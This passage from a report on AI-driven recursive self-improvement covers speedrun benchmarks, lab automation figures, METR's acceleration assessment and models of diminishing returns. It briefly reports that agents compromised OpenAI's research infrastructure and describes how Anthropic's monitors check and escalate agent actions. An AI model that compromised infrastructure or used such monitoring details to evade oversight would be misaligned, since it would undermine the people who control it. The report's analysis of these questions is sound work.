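The falling share would be consistent with a program that is using up the easy improvements, but the runs used different models and hardware, so they don't form a single series. Karpathy had also already tuned the third model carefully by hand.

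The agent's successes included a smaller batch size, which let the model take more training steps in its five minutes, and a different schedule for slowing down the learning at the end. These are sensible adjustments to existing settings. Some of the successes may have been due to chance, because an agent that tries 700 changes and keeps those that improve the score will keep a few that did so by luck.

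Karpathy partly addressed this worry by applying the 20 changes together to a larger model that hadn't been used to choose them. According to Verdent, the time needed to train it to the level of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80, an average of about 0.6% for each change. So the improvements added up and mostly weren't flukes, but it took about 35 experiments to find each one.

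The agent stayed the same throughout. It ran on a much larger language model than the one it was training, so a better-trained small model didn't help it find the next change.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public competition to train a small version of GPT-2, with 124 million adjustable numbers, to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible on the same eight-processor setup. It started in mid-2024 with a time of 45 minutes, and by May 2025 competitors had cut this to under 3 minutes. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 records by 36 contributors up to March 2026.

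Because every record comes with its code, the competition can also be used to test AI agents. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) gave agents the code for one record and asked them to match the next. It scored each attempt by the share of the human improvement it recovered. If people had cut the time from 10 minutes to 8, an agent that cut it to 9 would score 50%.

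Without hints, no agent averaged more than 20%. The best result with hints was 46%, from an agent given pseudocode, a description in words and a short paper about the change it was supposed to make. The agents also tended to do worse on later records, which involved harder changes to code that people had already optimised.

One experiment by Zhao and colleagues bears directly on Brown's question. They had their best agent build on its own code from the previous round instead of the human record. It recovered about 60% of the first improvement, about 20% of the second and none of the third. When it started the second round from the human code, it recovered about 60% of that round's improvement. So most of the decline in the second round came from the agent's own earlier work, which was evidently a poor base for further changes. A self-improving program always has to build on its own work,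 so it would face this problem in every round.

These agents used models from early 2025, such as OpenAI's o3-mini, and newer models are far more capable. In May 2026, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* reported that agents had beaten the human record on one track of the competition. Competitors on this track try to reach the target accuracy in the fewest training steps, and they may change only the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the model after each step), its schedules, the model's starting values and a few settings.

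The agents ran on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Over two weeks, they made about 10,000 training runs, which took about 14,000 processor-hours. Prime Intellect's archive of the runs gives these successive marks:

| Stage | Steps needed | Fewer than the previous mark |
|---|---|---|
| Standard optimiser | 3,500 | – |
| Best public record at the start | 3,225 | 7.9% |
| Agents' second wave | About 3,035 | 5.9% |
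| Agents' third wave | 2,930 | 3.5% |

The gains shrank, but people made the first of them, and the effort may have differed between waves. The human record had also reached 2,990 steps by the end, so the agents led by only 2%. Fewer steps may not mean less time, because a better optimiser might do more work in each step, as Perry's improved solver did.

Prime Intellect also ran a phase in which every idea had to pass a novelty check. Neither agent improved on the baseline in that phase, according to a company post that Trendshift reproduces. Coding agents also struggled in *NanoGPT-Bench*, an evaluation by the company Intology. They recovered only 9.3% of human progress, used most of their computing to adjust settings, and rarely tried new algorithms. These results are largely consistent with the record of 2,930 steps, because that track mainly rewards the kind of tuning that agents do well.

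### Slower progress after the first day

Later in 2026, Prime Intellect repeated the experiment with 18 newer models and no access to the internet, so that the agents couldn't copy other people's proposals. They started from a baseline of 3,290 steps, and the human record was by then 2,600. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* lists each model's best result and its position after 24 hours, from which the rate of progress follows:

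| Model | After 24 hours | Best result | Days taken | Steps saved on the first day | Steps saved per day afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 | 280 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 | 245 | 66 |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 | 165 | 75 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 | 110 | 81 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 | 130 | 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3,120 | 3,105 | 2.0 | 170 | 15 |

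All of these agents slowed down after the first day. Fable 5 took more than a week to double what it had saved in its first 24 hours. It was only slightly ahead of Opus 5 after a day, so much of its final lead came from making progress for longer.

This is the pattern Brown described to Yudkowsky for a mind of fixed intelligence working on a fixed problem. The agents had run out of improvements they could find quickly, but more were possible, since people had already got down to 2,600 steps. Prime Intellect noted that no run produced a fundamentally new method, and that all the successful techniques resembled ones already in the literature.

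Yudkowsky replied to Brown that a more intelligent mind would see a different list of improvements. The comparison between models gives him some support. Opus 4.8 closed 39% of the gap between the baseline and the human record in three days, and Opus 5 closed 54% in slightly less time. But Anthropic made Opus 5 more capable, and the better optimisers that Opus 4.8 found in this experiment did not contribute to that.

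### Whether the gains hold for larger models

An improvement that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. METR notes that training a model with 124 million adjustable numbers is probably very different from training one with 100 billion or more. Some speedrun ideas have also helped large models. The most notable is Muon, an optimiser that people invented for the competition. Zhao and colleagues report that it later proved useful in training much larger language models.

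The evidence for the agents' own discoveries is weaker. Karpathy's 20 changes worked on a larger model, but that model was still small by commercial standards. Google uses AlphaEvolve's tiling rule to train Gemini, but the saving was 1%. So far, larger reported speed-ups have come from code further removed from a leading model's real training run.

Published results probably make the agents look better than they are. METR (2026) observed in July that reports of AI contributions to problems like these favour successes, and that the size of the contributions is hard to compare with human effort. A list of records also leaves out failed attempts, and without a count of those, it is hard to tell whether each improvement takes more effort than the last. Karpathy's totals and Prime Intellect's archive of 10,000 runs are useful for this reason, though they come from small models.

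## A laboratory's whole research process, 2026

Making training code faster is only one part of building a language model. Someone also has to decide what to try, test it, interpret the results and commit to an expensive training run. At the leading laboratories, people and models now share this work, and each finished model helps to build the next. The improvement loop involves a whole company, rather than the single program Brown imagined running it alone.

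### From an idea to a new model

The work has roughly five steps, and AI has taken over much more of some than of others:

1. Ideas. People decide which problems matter and what to try. Models make suggestions, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of what coding agents wrote at OpenAI in August, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).
2. Code. At Anthropic, models write most of it, and people direct and review them.
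3. Experiments. A model can write an experiment, run it, find out why it crashed and try again, provided someone has set the goal.
4. Judging results. Models do some of the analysis. People decide which results to trust and which to pursue.
5. Large training runs. Models help to monitor the runs and repair faults. People decide whether to start one, scale it up or stop it.

Claude can help substantially with training runs. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, an engineer gave Claude access to the computers and very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time and found the cause in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that a person would have needed two to three days.

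*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that benchmark scores, the most common evidence, may not reflect how much of a laboratory's research AI does in practice. AI companies have better evidence, but they choose what to publish.

### Anthropic's code and its automation index

By Anthropic's count, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. The count covers lines that went into production and that the company could trace to Claude. Anthropic's leaders have given figures of 90% or more, which include scripts and experimental code. Anthropic considers the lower figure conservative because its tracing has gaps and people didn't write all of the remaining lines by hand.

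The share of lines of code that an AI writes is a poor guide to its share of the work. A compiler, for example, generates all of a program's machine instructions but does not do all of the programming.

In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. The company expects the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had already criticised the use of a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report. It objected to the sample size, the coarse questions and the framing, and cited its own research on how badly people estimate such things.

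Some of the extra output is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes to reduce one class of errors. The supervising engineer thought they would have taken a person four years, but Anthropic probably would never have assigned anyone to the job, so it gained the fixes without saving four years of work.

In September, Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index, which uses Epoch AI's scale from AL0 (AI plays no part in a task) to AL5 (AI works with no human involvement). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the levels that matter most here. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

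Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. (The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the starting point as 1% in March.) More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, but none was at AL5, which would require Claude to identify a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy the solution without human involvement.

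If 26% is a share of working time, and the work Claude leads took no time at all, the whole process would be only 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. To double its overall pace, Anthropic would also have to do the other 74% about one and a half times as fast. That is possible, since Claude collaborates on most of it, but the pace depends at least as much on the work Claude doesn't lead.

The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months may also exaggerate how much Claude changed. If many tasks were just short of AL4 in February, a modest improvement could have raised them all to that level. Anthropic built the index from its own records, including Slack messages, and has acknowledged that its own models made the ratings.

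### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of having an automated "research intern" by that month. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI bases this claim on its own measurements. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

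OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily. By mid-August, agents ran for a total of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that a person worked. Before June, they ran for less time in total than the human staff worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. But these figures measure what goes into the research, so an agent that spends a day on a bad idea adds as much to the total as one that spends it making a discovery.

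The figures on supervision are more informative. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. That figure excludes failed tasks, and OpenAI says that agents need more steering as tasks get more complex. Agents will probably need more help with jobs that last several days.

Interventions limit the agents' independence more than their usefulness. A researcher who spends ten minutes correcting an agent on a six-hour task still saves most of a working day. But the agent can't carry on alone overnight, and a researcher who supervises twenty agents may spend the whole day making corrections.

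OpenAI also reports that success rates generally rose between January and July, for both easy and hard tasks. The writer Ramez Naam, however, read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026). The two readings may cover different tasks or models, and success rates on everyday work are hard to interpret. Researchers may learn which jobs an agent can handle and delegate only those, which raises the rate even if the agent is no better. They may also delegate harder jobs as the agent improves, which can keep the rate flat despite a large improvement. OpenAI partly allows for this by grouping tasks according to how long they would take a person, but two six-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. Results from a fixed set of research tasks given to every new model would be better evidence.

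### Choosing questions and trusting answers

Both companies say that people still choose the research problems. Anthropic has tested whether Claude is getting better at a smaller version of this job, choosing the next step in an investigation.

The laboratory's researchers collected 129 moments from real sessions in which a person had taken the work in an unhelpful direction. They showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the person had made the better suggestion. It chose Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

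The test favours the models because it uses only moments when the person chose badly. In a separate set of 127 moments when the person had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. If both sets are typical, a model that wins 64% of the time on the first set would beat people overall only if people chose badly more than about two-thirds of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is a sign of improvement, but a researcher who always deferred to the model would probably do worse than one who never did.

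Claude did much better in a complete project that Anthropic described in April. The research question was whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Each method's score was the share it recovered of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. If those were 60% and 80%, a method that reached 70% would recover half of the gap.

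Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in a week, while a group of Claude agents recovered 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to ordinary research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors assessed the results and rejected both. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome when tested on one of the papers, so the failure was probably not specific to Claude.

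Two cases are very few, and authors may be too harsh on an approach that differs from their own. Still, the cases contrast usefully with Anthropic's project, where the agents had a score to raise and could try something, check the score and try again, as AlphaEvolve does. A research paper has no such score. Its authors have to decide what would count as an answer and whether the evidence supports it, and the agents in these two cases apparently did this badly.

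Anthropic argues that this weakness may matter less than it seems. Paradigm-shifting ideas arrive years apart, and in between researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. If Claude does nearly all of that work, each researcher can direct far more than before, even if Claude never develops good judgement. Hanson made much the same point to Yudkowsky on the Extropians list when he said growth comes mainly from many small improvements. He meant it as a reason to doubt a sudden take-off, but it is also a reason to think an AI with no great ideas could speed up research a good deal.

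### Where the work piles up

If one step speeds up and the others don't, unfinished work collects in front of the slower ones. In the clearest figures, which come from outside the AI laboratories, the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised software developers' coding activity by as much as 180%, while releases of finished software rose by only 30%. At that upper figure, each release took more than twice as much coding as before. Downloads did not rise to match either, so the additional software may not have been very useful.

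The simplest explanation is that a release also needs testing, review and decisions, which AI had not sped up nearly as much as writing code. The extra code may instead have gone into quality or into projects that developers will release later. A laboratory also has to test, review and decide, and it has other steps that take longer.

Anthropic has another bottleneck besides code review, because its staff produce far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' time.

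One response is to have models review code too. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change to Anthropic's code. Anthropic tested it on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's website. That is impressive, since human engineers had missed all of them, but the reviewer would still have missed about two-thirds. A reviewer similar to the program that wrote the code may also miss the same kinds of mistakes.

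People can inspect only a tiny part of what the agents do. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time on its main internal platform. A monitoring program checks each action before the agent carries it out. That month it made more than a billion decisions and blocked about one action in 47,000, or over 20,000 in total. A second program flags roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week for closer automated review, and passes about 50 of them to people. As research speeds up, the laboratory relies more on models to detect when other models go wrong.

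Computing is another limit. OpenAI's researchers ran a record number of experiments per person in August, but they also had far more computing than in 2025. In July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and in August it tightened the rules for its new model, Astra. Within a week, the computing that researchers assigned to training experiments on models of Astra's class fell by a further 59%. Other models took up about 85% of the freed computing, which suggests that researchers had more experiments waiting and could have used still more computing. If so, AI that produces ideas faster will mostly add to the experiments waiting, unless it also gets better at picking the ones worth running.

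### Whether AI has doubled the pace

Each step has its own measure, so Anthropic also tracks the pace of the whole process. It mainly asks whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the rate at which its models improve. A doubling does not count if it is brief or if it comes from more computing, more staff or a lucky discovery.

Anthropic wrote in its public risk report in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of 2. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic was less definite in a private version, where its central estimate was just below 2. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the overall speedup was above 2.

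In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the document of test results published with the model in September, Anthropic again found no sustained doubling attributable to AI. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the card's estimate of the speed-up was 1.5 or more.

METR published an independent assessment on 5 November, after its staff had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October with access to internal data and to results from unreleased models. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

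METR relied partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The pace is the number of points that the best models gain in a year. If the score used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19, the pace is 1.9 times what it was. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists several versions of the estimate, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds the figure that Anthropic had published with a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5:

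| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's card for Haiku 5.5, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 |
| METR, with those models included | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, with other developers' models included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, possibly nearer 1.3 or 3 |

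METR suggested two explanations for the low figure of 1.4. The index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would make the recent rise look too steep. Or other developers may tune their models to the benchmarks more than Anthropic does.

METR also estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the overall pace has doubled, then AI alone raised it to 1.8 times its original rate, which falls short of the doubling criterion. The overall pace would have to reach 2.25 times the original rate for AI's contribution alone to amount to a doubling. The Opus 5.5 card and METR's report can therefore both be right, although they sound contradictory.

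The estimate is too uncertain to show whether AI has pushed the pace past the threshold. If the true pace is 3, AI accounts for 2.6, well past the threshold. If it is 1.3, AI accounts for only 1.24. After reading the report, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. METR also found that the public version of the August report had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

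It is hard to be sure that AI is the cause. METR is confident that Anthropic did not simply increase its training compute faster, but people can also speed up progress by finding a better method. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI ability and traced it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably contributed to Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 too. It adds that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison.

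Anthropic staff gave a much higher figure. In informal polls, users of its best internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and an individual's speed is not the same as the company's. Even if the staff are right, the two figures are compatible. By Amdahl's law, if AI made 55% of the research process 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole process would go about twice as fast.

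Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. This is a reasonable concern, but the removals leave METR's judgement as the main public evidence, and METR acknowledges that much of what it saw could be interpreted in several ways.

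### A loop that is starting, or one that is still too weak

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". He called on AI companies to slow down so that safety work could catch up. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had made a similar appeal a few days earlier, as Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

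METR's assessment supports Amodei more strongly than anything public did when he wrote. Models are helping to build better models, the effect is large enough to show in a whole company's pace, and METR thinks AI's contribution has grown over time. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in computing, data or methods in the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in this finding because its view of possible bottlenecks changed several times during the work.

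One reason to think the loop is still too weak to sustain itself is how much people contribute. METR found that Anthropic's researchers use AI mostly as an assistant, and McCandlish reads its report as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could build whatever an experiment needed, but they couldn't produce research that the original authors accepted. Without people, the work would probably soon stop.

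This is a strong argument that Anthropic does not already have something like Brown's program. It is a weaker argument that progress won't keep accelerating, because the researchers will still be there, and they and the models can together form a self-improving loop if each new model speeds up the team enough.

AI's help with research is enough to sustain self-improvement only if it keeps raising the pace of progress. Suppose a laboratory used to make one year's worth of progress each year, and AI doubles that. If later models are no more helpful, the laboratory keeps making two years' worth of progress each year, a large but one-time increase. To sustain self-improvement, the models it builds at that pace must raise it again, to three or four years' worth, even though the easier improvements have already been made.

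METR measured one change of pace over about a year, which fits either pattern. A second measurement in late 2027, made the same way, would distinguish them far better. If Anthropic were still progressing at about twice the old rate, AI would look like a very good tool that people had finished adopting. If the rate had doubled again without a matching rise in computing or staff, the increase would be much harder to explain without a loop.

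## When returns diminish: the cases compared

Whether better models keep raising the pace of progress depends on how much harder each improvement is to find than the last. The earlier programs faced the same question on a smaller scale:

| Case | What it could rewrite | What stayed fixed | Who or what judged a change | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EURISKO | Its heuristics, its kinds of slot and some of its own code | The starting concepts for each domain | Worth scores, and Lenat | It ran short of promising tasks, for disputed reasons |
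| Perry's program | Its mix of heuristics | The test problems and the ways of altering a solver | A numerical "IQ" score | No further gain in the time allowed, after two or three rounds |
| Gödel machine | All of its software | The hardware | A proof | Nobody has built a full version |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its scaffold | The language model, the tests and the choice of parents | Scores on coding tasks | The run ended after 80 new agents |
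| Hyperagents | The scaffold and the procedure for improving it | The language model and the scoring | Scores on each task | The runs ended |
| AlphaEvolve, on Gemini's kernel | The rule for choosing tile sizes | The rest of the training code | Timed runs | The kernel took up only about 5% of training time |
| NanoGPT speedrun agents | The optimiser and a few settings | The agents themselves | Training steps needed to reach a target | Progress slowed sharply after the first day |
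| An AI laboratory such as Anthropic | Code, training methods and the next model | People's control over the main decisions | People, with help from models | Nothing yet |

These cases ended for different reasons. Perry's program may have used up its heuristics, Amdahl's law limited the gain from a faster kernel, and the speedrun agents had trouble finding further improvements that people had shown to be possible. The Darwin Gödel Machine's programmers stopped the run, so nobody knows where it would have stalled.

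*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot may clear the low branches quickly and still be no use higher up. People could then bring a taller robot, much as happened in several of these cases when a newer language model replaced an older one. In an AI laboratory, the robots also help build the taller robot. The question is whether they get taller faster than the remaining apples get harder to reach.

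### The returns parameter

Economists measure diminishing returns with a parameter called r. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the AI strategy group Forethought, defines r as the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Software doubles when it needs half the computing for the same job. Doubling all past research therefore makes software four times as efficient if r is 2, but only about 1.4 times as efficient if r is 0.5.

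Suppose AI does all the research, on a fixed number of computers. Write A for software efficiency and E for the total research effort so far. The threshold for acceleration follows in four steps:

1. By the definition of r, A is proportional to E^r.
2. To double A, the researchers must therefore multiply E by 2^(1/r).
3. When A doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so research proceeds twice as fast.
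4. Each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last, and the workforce is twice as large. It therefore takes 2^(1/r) / 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long.

If r = 0.7 and the field has already done 100 researcher-years of work, the first doubling takes another 169 researcher-years and the second takes 455, or 2.69 times as many. With twice the workforce, the second doubling takes about 1.35 times as long as the first.

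In continuous form, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(1 − 1/r). The exponent is negative when r is below 1, so growth slows as software improves. It is zero when r is 1 and positive when r is above 1. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 100 days.

| r | Each doubling takes | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | Length of the eleventh doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long as the last | 14.6 years | 5.3 years |
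| 1 | As long as the last | 2.7 years | 100 days |
| 1.3 | 0.85 times as long as the last | 1.5 years | 20 days |

With r = 1.3, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and infinitely many would fit into 677 days, about 6.8 times the length of the first.

Like Finney's intelligence gain, the returns parameter has a threshold of 1. But it describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, which need not be an explosion in intelligence.

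### Ord's objection: the time for one round

No real process will complete infinitely many doublings in 677 days. The philosopher Toby Ord explains one reason in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The equations treat improvement as continuous, as if every tiny gain immediately sped up the search for the next. In practice, researchers have to design, train and test a better system before it can help them. Ord calls the time each cycle takes the generation time.

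If every round takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many rounds fit into any finite period. Each round adds a finite amount, so the total gain over that period is finite, however fast the gains grow. The total can reach infinity by a fixed date only if the time per round approaches zero quickly enough. Infinitely many rounds fit into two years if they take 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on, but not if they take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, because the total time then grows without limit.

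The gain per round matters much less than the schedule. Even a fixed gain each round would be enough to reach infinity on the first schedule, while no finite gain per round would be enough on the second.

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. By his estimates, a new scaffold can take seconds, but better training methods take months and a new technology for making chips takes decades. The quick loops change only a small part of what makes AI good at research, so he expects them to stop producing gains unless the slower parts improve too. The frozen language model in the Darwin Gödel Machine is an example of a slower part.

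This rules out infinite growth but not very fast growth. Suppose r is 1.3, each round doubles efficiency, and no round can take less than 30 days. The first eight rounds get steadily shorter and take 488 days in total. After that, every round takes 30 days, and efficiency still rises about 4,000-fold in the next year. Ord warns that an AI running at only ten times the human pace would bring a decade of progress each year, with many of the same dangers.

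His argument also limits what anyone can learn from early measurements. If monthly growth rises from 10% to 20% to 30%, progress is accelerating, but this doesn't show that the growth curve will become vertical, which depends on how the process behaves much later. Measurements of r over a few years are evidence about those years, and r could fall below 1 soon after.

(Ord also uses the letter r, but for the power of A that determines how much A increases per unit of time. The threshold is 1 for his quantity too, although other values don't match.)

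### Estimates of r

To estimate r, researchers compare the growth of software efficiency with the growth of research effort. If both triple every year, each tripling of effort has brought one tripling of efficiency, so r is 1. This method works only while both grow steadily.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects published estimates of how fast research effort and software efficiency grow. Epoch AI and others estimate that staff numbers at leading laboratories grow two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold. The paper therefore assumes that research effort triples each year. For software, it uses a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computing needed to train a model to a given level falls by two-thirds a year, which means that efficiency also triples. This gives an r of about 1, almost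 exactly at the threshold.

Other estimates of software progress lead to very different answers. Whitfill and colleagues and Anson Ho of Epoch AI looked at the whole process of building a model. Gundlach and colleagues looked only at pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and found faster progress for large models than for small ones. The last column is this report's own calculation, which assumes that research effort triples each year.

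| What the estimate covers | Improvement per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models (Gundlach and colleagues) | 1.5 times | 0.4 |
| Pretraining, leading models (Gundlach and colleagues) | 2.5 times | 0.8 |
| Time to train a model as good as GPT-2, 2019 to 2026 | 2.5 times | 0.9 |
| Pretraining (Ho and colleagues) | 3 times | 1.0 |
| Whole process (Whitfill and colleagues) | 3.5 times | 1.1 |
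| Whole process (Ho) | 10 times | 2.1 |

The estimates of effort are also uncertain. If research effort doubled each year instead of tripling, every value of r in the table would be about 1.6 times as large. But OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort has recently grown much faster than threefold a year without a matching rise in software progress, r is lower than in the table.

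In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) conclude that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research. Cunningham and colleagues also attribute to them, and to an earlier study by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, the finding that a fixed number of human researchers could not keep software progress accelerating without additional feedback. The two findings are compatible because better software increases the number of AI researchers but not the number of human ones.

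The evidence doesn't settle whether r is above or below 1, and the difference matters. In the earlier example, raising r from 0.7 to 1.3 cuts the time for ten doublings from 14.6 years to 1.5.

### Whether scarce computing caps the process

The derivation assumed that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research. But researchers also need computing for experiments, so more of them sharing the same computers might wait longer for results. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used only about 10% of its 2024 research computing for the final training runs of its models, and the rest for experiments and other training.

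The effect on the threshold can be large. Cunningham and colleagues note that if a company spends sensibly, an input's share of the budget shows how much research gains from a little more of that input. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing leading models. Suppose, for simplicity, that experiments account for the other two-thirds. If AI labour doubles and the number of experiments stays the same, research speeds up by only 26% (a factor of 2^(1/3)). Progress then accelerates only if r is above 3, which is higher than any estimate in the table.

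*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* answers that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient too. If software efficiency doubles, the laboratory may be able to run more experiments on the same machines. The required value of r depends on how many more:

| When software efficiency doubles, an experiment costs | Research speeds up by | r needed for acceleration |
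|---|---|---|
| The same | 26% | 3 |
| 29% less | 59% | 1.5 |
| Half as much | 100% | 1 |

The answer holds if researchers can keep testing ideas on models of today's ability, since those models get cheaper to train. It fails if they need to test each idea on models close to the current best, because laboratories tend to spend efficiency gains on making models better, which keeps the largest experiments expensive. Cunningham and colleagues consider it unclear whether the need for experiments grows with the size of the final training run.

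Gundlach's finding that algorithms have improved faster at large scale makes this worry more serious. In an extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues describe, a better algorithm helps only if there is enough computing to use it. A laboratory with a fixed number of machines could then keep inventing better algorithms but would eventually gain nothing from them. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a more hopeful interpretation, that researchers have looked for methods that suit large machines because computing has grown quickly. If computing stopped growing, researchers might look for other kinds of methods and find them.

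Whitfill and Wu used changes in the relative prices of labour and computing to estimate how well one can replace the other in AI research. Their results were inconclusive. A laboratory could find out by giving some teams twice the staff and others twice the computing, but this would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour instead of human labour in such an experiment, or asking managers how much faster they would progress with more of each.

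Computing power already seems to be scarce at OpenAI, where other models quickly took up most of what the August restrictions freed. But the supply can grow, because better models earn more money, which laboratories can spend on more computers. Davidson and other economists have shown that this economic loop and the software loop can together accelerate progress when neither would alone. The economic loop is slower because it requires new factories, power stations and data centres. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

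### How strong the loop is now

AI does not yet do all the research, so the present loop is weaker than the one in the derivation. Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate how much weaker. They ask whether AI could keep progress accelerating without any growth in staff, computing or other outside inputs, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. This requires the product of three quantities to exceed 1:

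Loop strength = r × (how much ability rises with software efficiency) × (how much research effort rises with ability)

They take r as 1 and measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. From the historical relationship between computing and index scores, they estimate that each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points. To sustain acceleration, a 4.5-point gain must double research effort, which means roughly 15% more effort per point.

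Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. On these figures, Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

The best available estimate of the actual gain in research productivity is about 9% a point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI in engineering. The estimate depends on research productivity having risen fourfold since then, as Anthropic's staff estimated in the survey on Mythos Preview. At 9% a point, doubling software efficiency would raise research effort by about 48%, less than the 100% needed.

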